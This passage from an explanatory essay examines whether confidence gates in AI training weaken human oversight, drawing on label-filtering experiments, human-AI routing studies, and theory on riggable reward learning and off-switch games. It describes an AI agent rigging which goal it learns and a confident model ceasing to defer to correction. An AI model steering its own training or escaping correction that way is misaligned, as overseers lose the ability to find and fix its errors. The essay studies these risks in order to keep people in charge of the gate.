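where m is the general model's margin in favour of the label and β controls how quickly the weight falls. If a person prefers B in the two pairs from the first worked example and β is 1, the label that contradicts a 2-point gap gets a weight of 0.14 and the label that contradicts a 0.2-point gap gets 0.82. Without weights, the two labels would pull on the reward gap with forces of 0.88 and 0.55. With them, the forces are 0.12 and 0.45, so the label that contradicts the model most now has the weaker effect.

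Oh et al. tested this on PRISM ratings from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. The table shows average accuracy for an older, small reward model. The last column covers only labels that contradict the general model, so that model gets all of them wrong by definition.

| Training | All of a country's labels | Labels that contradict the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% |
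| All of the country's labels | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

With the filter alone, the model did worse than chance overall, because almost all the labels it trained on contradicted the general model. With the weights added, it was slightly more accurate than ordinary training while using about half of the data, and much more accurate on the labels that contradicted the general model. The tuned version was the most accurate overall, but it lost nearly all of the advantage on those labels. Its looser filter also kept some labels that the general model agreed with. Oh and colleagues don't treat a high score in the last column as a success in itself, since it may mean that the model has learned extreme or mistaken preferences.

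The choice of labels mattered. Keeping the same number of labels at random, with the same weights, gave 60.3% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the researchers' filter. But the method did not carry over well to a newer and larger reward model, where ordinary training reached 62.9% and the combination 61.4%. All the data was in English. Each country also has its own minorities, and the method could treat their labels as errors if they contradict the general model too strongly.

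The weights and ordinary label filters both rest on the assumption that a label is less trustworthy the more strongly it contradicts a model. Labels that reflect a strongly held minority view would be the first to lose weight or be removed. Developers who know which annotator gave each label can test the assumption before relying on it by counting how many labels the filter removes from each annotator. If each person in the careless population labels ten similar pairs, a filter that favours A will remove about three of each person's labels. In the divided population, it will remove all ten labels from 30% of people and none from the rest.

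## Whether confidence gates weaken human oversight

In training, human oversight is people's ability to find and correct what a model has learned wrongly. A confidence gate can change the accuracy of the combined human and model labels, the share of cases that people see, and who chooses those cases. Developers usually report only the accuracy. Accuracy can rise while people see fewer cases and lose control over which ones they see, so a gate that improves the training data may still make the remaining mistakes harder to find.

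### Sending doubtful facts to people

The strongest evidence for gating comes from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI rater with people at checking 1,918 factual sentences written by the company's Gemini chatbot. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict among the rest. The rater's confidence was the share of those outputs that gave that verdict. The researchers recruited 475 people with no special training in fact-checking, who gave an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

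The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the untrained people was right on 80.6%. The researchers then let people decide the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and kept the AI's verdict on the rest, which combines query selection with label substitution. People were right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

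The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same 1,918 sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 sentences, but a threshold chosen this way will usually do somewhat worse on new data. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

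Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority answer was then right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. In a related experiment, also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Practice may explain part of the rise to 91.3%, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, seeing the search results and quotations no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

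### The errors nobody reviewed

According to the published figures, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of the 1,918 sentences, or about 236. About 111 of those mistakes were among the 280 sentences that people decided, an error rate of 39.5%. The other roughly 125 were in sentences that the gate would never have sent to anyone.

| | All sentences | Decided by people | Decided by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
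| Number of sentences | 1,918 | 280 | 1,638 |
| AI's errors | 236 | 111 | 125 |
| AI's accuracy | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92.4% |
| Untrained majority's errors | 372 | 80 | 292 |
| Untrained majority's accuracy | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82.2% |

The gate was good at finding errors. People saw 280 sentences, 15% of the total, which contained 47% of the AI's mistakes. A random 280 would have contained only about 15% of the mistakes, or 34. But even if people had judged all 280 perfectly, overall accuracy would have been at most 93.5%, because they never saw the other mistakes. In the version with evidence, nobody had reviewed about three quarters of the remaining errors.

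Sending every sentence to the same people would not have solved this. On the 1,638 sentences that the AI decided, their majority vote was wrong 292 times and the AI was wrong 125 times, so when the two disagreed, the AI would have been right at least 70% of the time. Leaving these sentences to the AI therefore produced more accurate labels, but the 125 errors still matter for oversight, and finding them would take better reviewers. The researchers know about these errors only because trained raters had judged every sentence. In ordinary use those judgments would not exist, and the gate's output would not distinguish the 125 errors from the 1,513 correct answers.

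### When routing adds almost nothing

A larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, is much less encouraging. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive messages, deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and checking facts. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of items, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

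They made different mistakes. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a perfect router, which always picks a correct answer if there is one, would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. A real router has to guess, and its accuracy is

AI's accuracy + share sent to people where only they are right − share sent to people where only the AI is right

Sending a random half of the items to people would therefore gain about 6.4 points and lose about 7.8.

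Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of people with a model. For each, they reported the routing policy that did best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it is. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, the people or the AI. Some configurations did help. Routing between Sonnet and unassisted people by how consistently each answered scored about 68% over all the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect router.

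Accuracy was also a poor measure of how much people contributed. One routing rule, fitted to predict whether the people or the model Gemini 3 Flash would be right, chose Gemini on every test item. It was therefore wrong on all 418 items that only the people got right, yet its accuracy was within a point of the best router's for that pairing. A developer who looked only at accuracy could remove people from the process almost without noticing.

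Missed corrections were far more common on the three datasets about unsafe plans and deception, where oversight matters most. On these, a router based on the consistency of answers and two based on a language model's reading of the question all missed the same 59% or so of the items that only people got right, compared with 3–4% on the other five datasets. On unsafe robot plans, Sonnet's confident errors blocked 39 correct answers from people. Its wrong answers were unanimous, and the router favoured the AI when both sides were equally consistent.

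The study also tested two kinds of AI assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, but their answers moved closer to the model's:

| Assistance | People's accuracy overall | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right |
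|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Partly completed task from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Different people took part with and without assistance, and the records do not show that the researchers assigned them at random, so assistance may not be the only cause. But the pattern matches the DeepMind finding that people rely on an AI's verdict when they can see it. If a gate shows reviewers the model's answer, they could complete the same number of reviews but miss many of the corrections they would otherwise have made.

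### Why the two studies may disagree

Rishub Jain led both projects, so the difference is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea. The DeepMind researchers trained their AI rater for a single task and measured its confidence from about 33 usable outputs per sentence. Shi and colleagues used general-purpose models on eight tasks, measured consistency from five outputs, and fitted one threshold across several datasets. They used separate training items to fit it, which is a fairer test than choosing it on the evaluation set.

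The choice of tasks probably matters too. Shi and colleagues selected datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, which removed most of the easy cases that a gate can safely leave to an AI. A model's low confidence is useful for routing only if people do better than the model in those cases. When Sonnet's answers were split, people won more disagreements than Sonnet on questions about different cultures (33 to 17) but fewer on reasoning puzzles (11 to 17).

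Both studies needed reference answers, so they apply only partly to preference data. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about human preferences. That is true of a person's own preferences, but annotators often judge on behalf of somebody else. In one of the 2026 datasets, the task was to identify which of two replies the user in a conversation had preferred. Other people matched the user's choice on 46% of the test items and Sonnet on 53%, although the test left out earlier parts of the conversation that might have helped.

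### Learners that can steer their own learning

In both studies, researchers set the rule and the AI only supplied a number. A more theoretical worry concerns a model that can influence which human judgments it learns from and benefits from some lessons more than others.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed agents that learn what their goal should be while pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child with the banker goal, while being a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the doctor goal, so the banker goal is easier to satisfy.

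A learning process is **riggable** if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. It is **uninfluenceable** if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so that its actions can reveal the answer but never determine it. The same rule, "ask a parent", can have either property:

| What the child believes about the parents | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
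|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Decides the goal if they disagree, but favours neither on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the goal | Riggable |

In the last case the child isn't really learning anything. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor". Under its rules, it treated the two goals as equally likely until it asked, so it went for the banker's money without asking. It valued this plan at 4.9, but the plan scored −0.1 on the goal that either parent would have given it. An agent that had to act on the answer it would have received scored 0.9.

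That remedy makes the learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what the agent would have learned under some fixed default behaviour. It requires developers to decide a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem because oversight requires such modification. In practice, developers have to let people modify the process while preventing the model from doing so.

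A label filter can steer learning in a similar way even if the model has no aims, because dropping labels that contradict the model's answer raises its expected confidence in that answer.

### Why a confident model stops asking

On a more hopeful argument, uncertainty itself gives a model a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than acting, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

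The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman, Alice. Suppose the robot thinks any value to her from −40 to 60 is equally likely. Booking without asking is then worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

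Neth adds that the robot may misunderstand Alice's answer. The last two columns extend his example to a robot that does so at the same fixed rate whether or not she likes the hotel.

| Possible value of the booking | Book without asking | Ask, no errors | Ask, 5% errors | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.7 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 1.2% |

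The robot in the second row is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, and it should stop asking if more than about one answer in 80 is wrong. The untrained majority in the DeepMind study was wrong on 19% of sentences. At that error rate, the robot in the first row would still ask, but the one in the second would not. This reasoning behind a confidence gate is sound as long as the robot's estimate is reliable.

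The estimate may be wrong, which is a problem for oversight. A model that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the model's method of learning was right. But if the model started from a false assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, more data can make it confident in the wrong conclusion, and further objections won't change that conclusion because the model has already accounted for them. Uncertainty can't make up for a faulty learning method, though it can still be useful while the model has much left to learn.

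Differences in knowledge weaken the argument further. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the best joint strategy can require an AI not to ask, even when the person is perfectly rational. In one example, only the user knows which version of an operating system a computer runs, and only the AI knows which version its code suits. Always asking is worth 1 on average, while running the older, less risky kind of code without asking is worth 1.75. Giving the person more information can even make the AI defer less.

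### When deferring less is right

None of this shows that a model should always accept a human label. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders can do better than one that follows every order, unless the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains. A label filter that reverses an obvious mistake relies on the same logic.

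The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, adding irrelevant features to that model made the robot obey more and did little damage. Removing some of the features that the person cared about made it obey less than it should have, and it could then do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. A reward model that can't represent tact, for instance, would classify tactful choices as errors with high confidence.

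One proposed test checks whether the robot's model is suitable. The robot first obeys every order for a fixed period and records whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no other orders. With a suitable model, the answer should almost always be yes. If it is often no, the model probably lacks something important, and the robot should stay obedient. With a trial period of ten orders, a robot using this test did better than the original robot when features were missing from its model and just as well when none were.

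### Which gates the argument reaches

The argument about steering applies only to a model that supplies its own confidence, learns from the labels that get through, and gives some weight to what it will learn when it acts. Few current gates meet all three conditions. A filter that uses a frozen public reward model meets none of them. The model in training can't alter such a filter, although the two may make the same mistakes.

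Self-training and filters based on the trained model's own margin, such as the one in *PLC-DPO*, meet the first two conditions. The model's confidence shapes its later training, but ordinary training on labelled pairs creates no incentive for it to favour one label over another. The danger is therefore that the model's existing judgements become entrenched, rather than that it steers its own training. The same applies to weak-to-strong methods that favour a student's answers over its supervisor's.

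An AI agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval, and whose developers later train it on the answers, comes closest to meeting all three. It meets them all if training has also given it aims that extend beyond the current task. Armstrong and colleagues built the incentive into their simulated agents, so their results don't show how often it would arise in a language model. The results do show that a developer shouldn't let this kind of agent control the gate.

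### Keeping people in charge of the gate

People should choose some of the cases themselves. Random audits are the simplest way, because the model can't influence which cases are drawn. They also come close to the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose, since people would label those cases whatever the model's confidence. Developers can add cases from areas where mistakes could do serious harm. Shi and colleagues' results suggest starting with deception and unsafe actions, where routers missed the most human corrections.

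The people who check these cases do not need to have the final say on each one. In the DeepMind study, letting the untrained majority overrule the AI on the 1,638 confident sentences would have more than doubled the number of errors. Sending disagreements to trained raters would be better. Reviewers should also give their own judgment before they see the model's, or see only the model's evidence.

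Thresholds should come from outside the model. Developers can set them using labelled data kept out of training, and require a person to approve any change. A fixed threshold isn't enough, because training can raise a model's confidence. If half of the 280 doubtful sentences rose above 0.62 after an update, people would see only 140. Developers can prevent this by also fixing a minimum share of cases for human review and rechecking the threshold after every update. They could also use the trial period from Milli and colleagues, in which they would collect and use every human label for a while, record what the gate would have done with each, and switch it on only if those decisions hold up.

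Finally, developers should keep the labels that a filter drops or reverses, along with who gave them, the model's version and confidence, and the rule that applied. This costs almost nothing compared with collecting the labels, and lets developers undo the filter's decision if a later model or a human reviewer disagrees with it. The log would also be an efficient place to look for the model's errors. In the earlier example of 9,000 confident pairs, the filter dropped 900 correct labels and 800 incorrect ones. A reviewer who sampled the dropped labels would find a mistake by the model about 53% of the time, compared with about 11% in a random audit of all 9,000 pairs.

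The log works only for label filtering. In query selection and label substitution, nobody asks for a human label on the items the gate skips, so there is no rejected label to review. Developers can record which items people never saw, but they can learn what people think of those items only by asking them.
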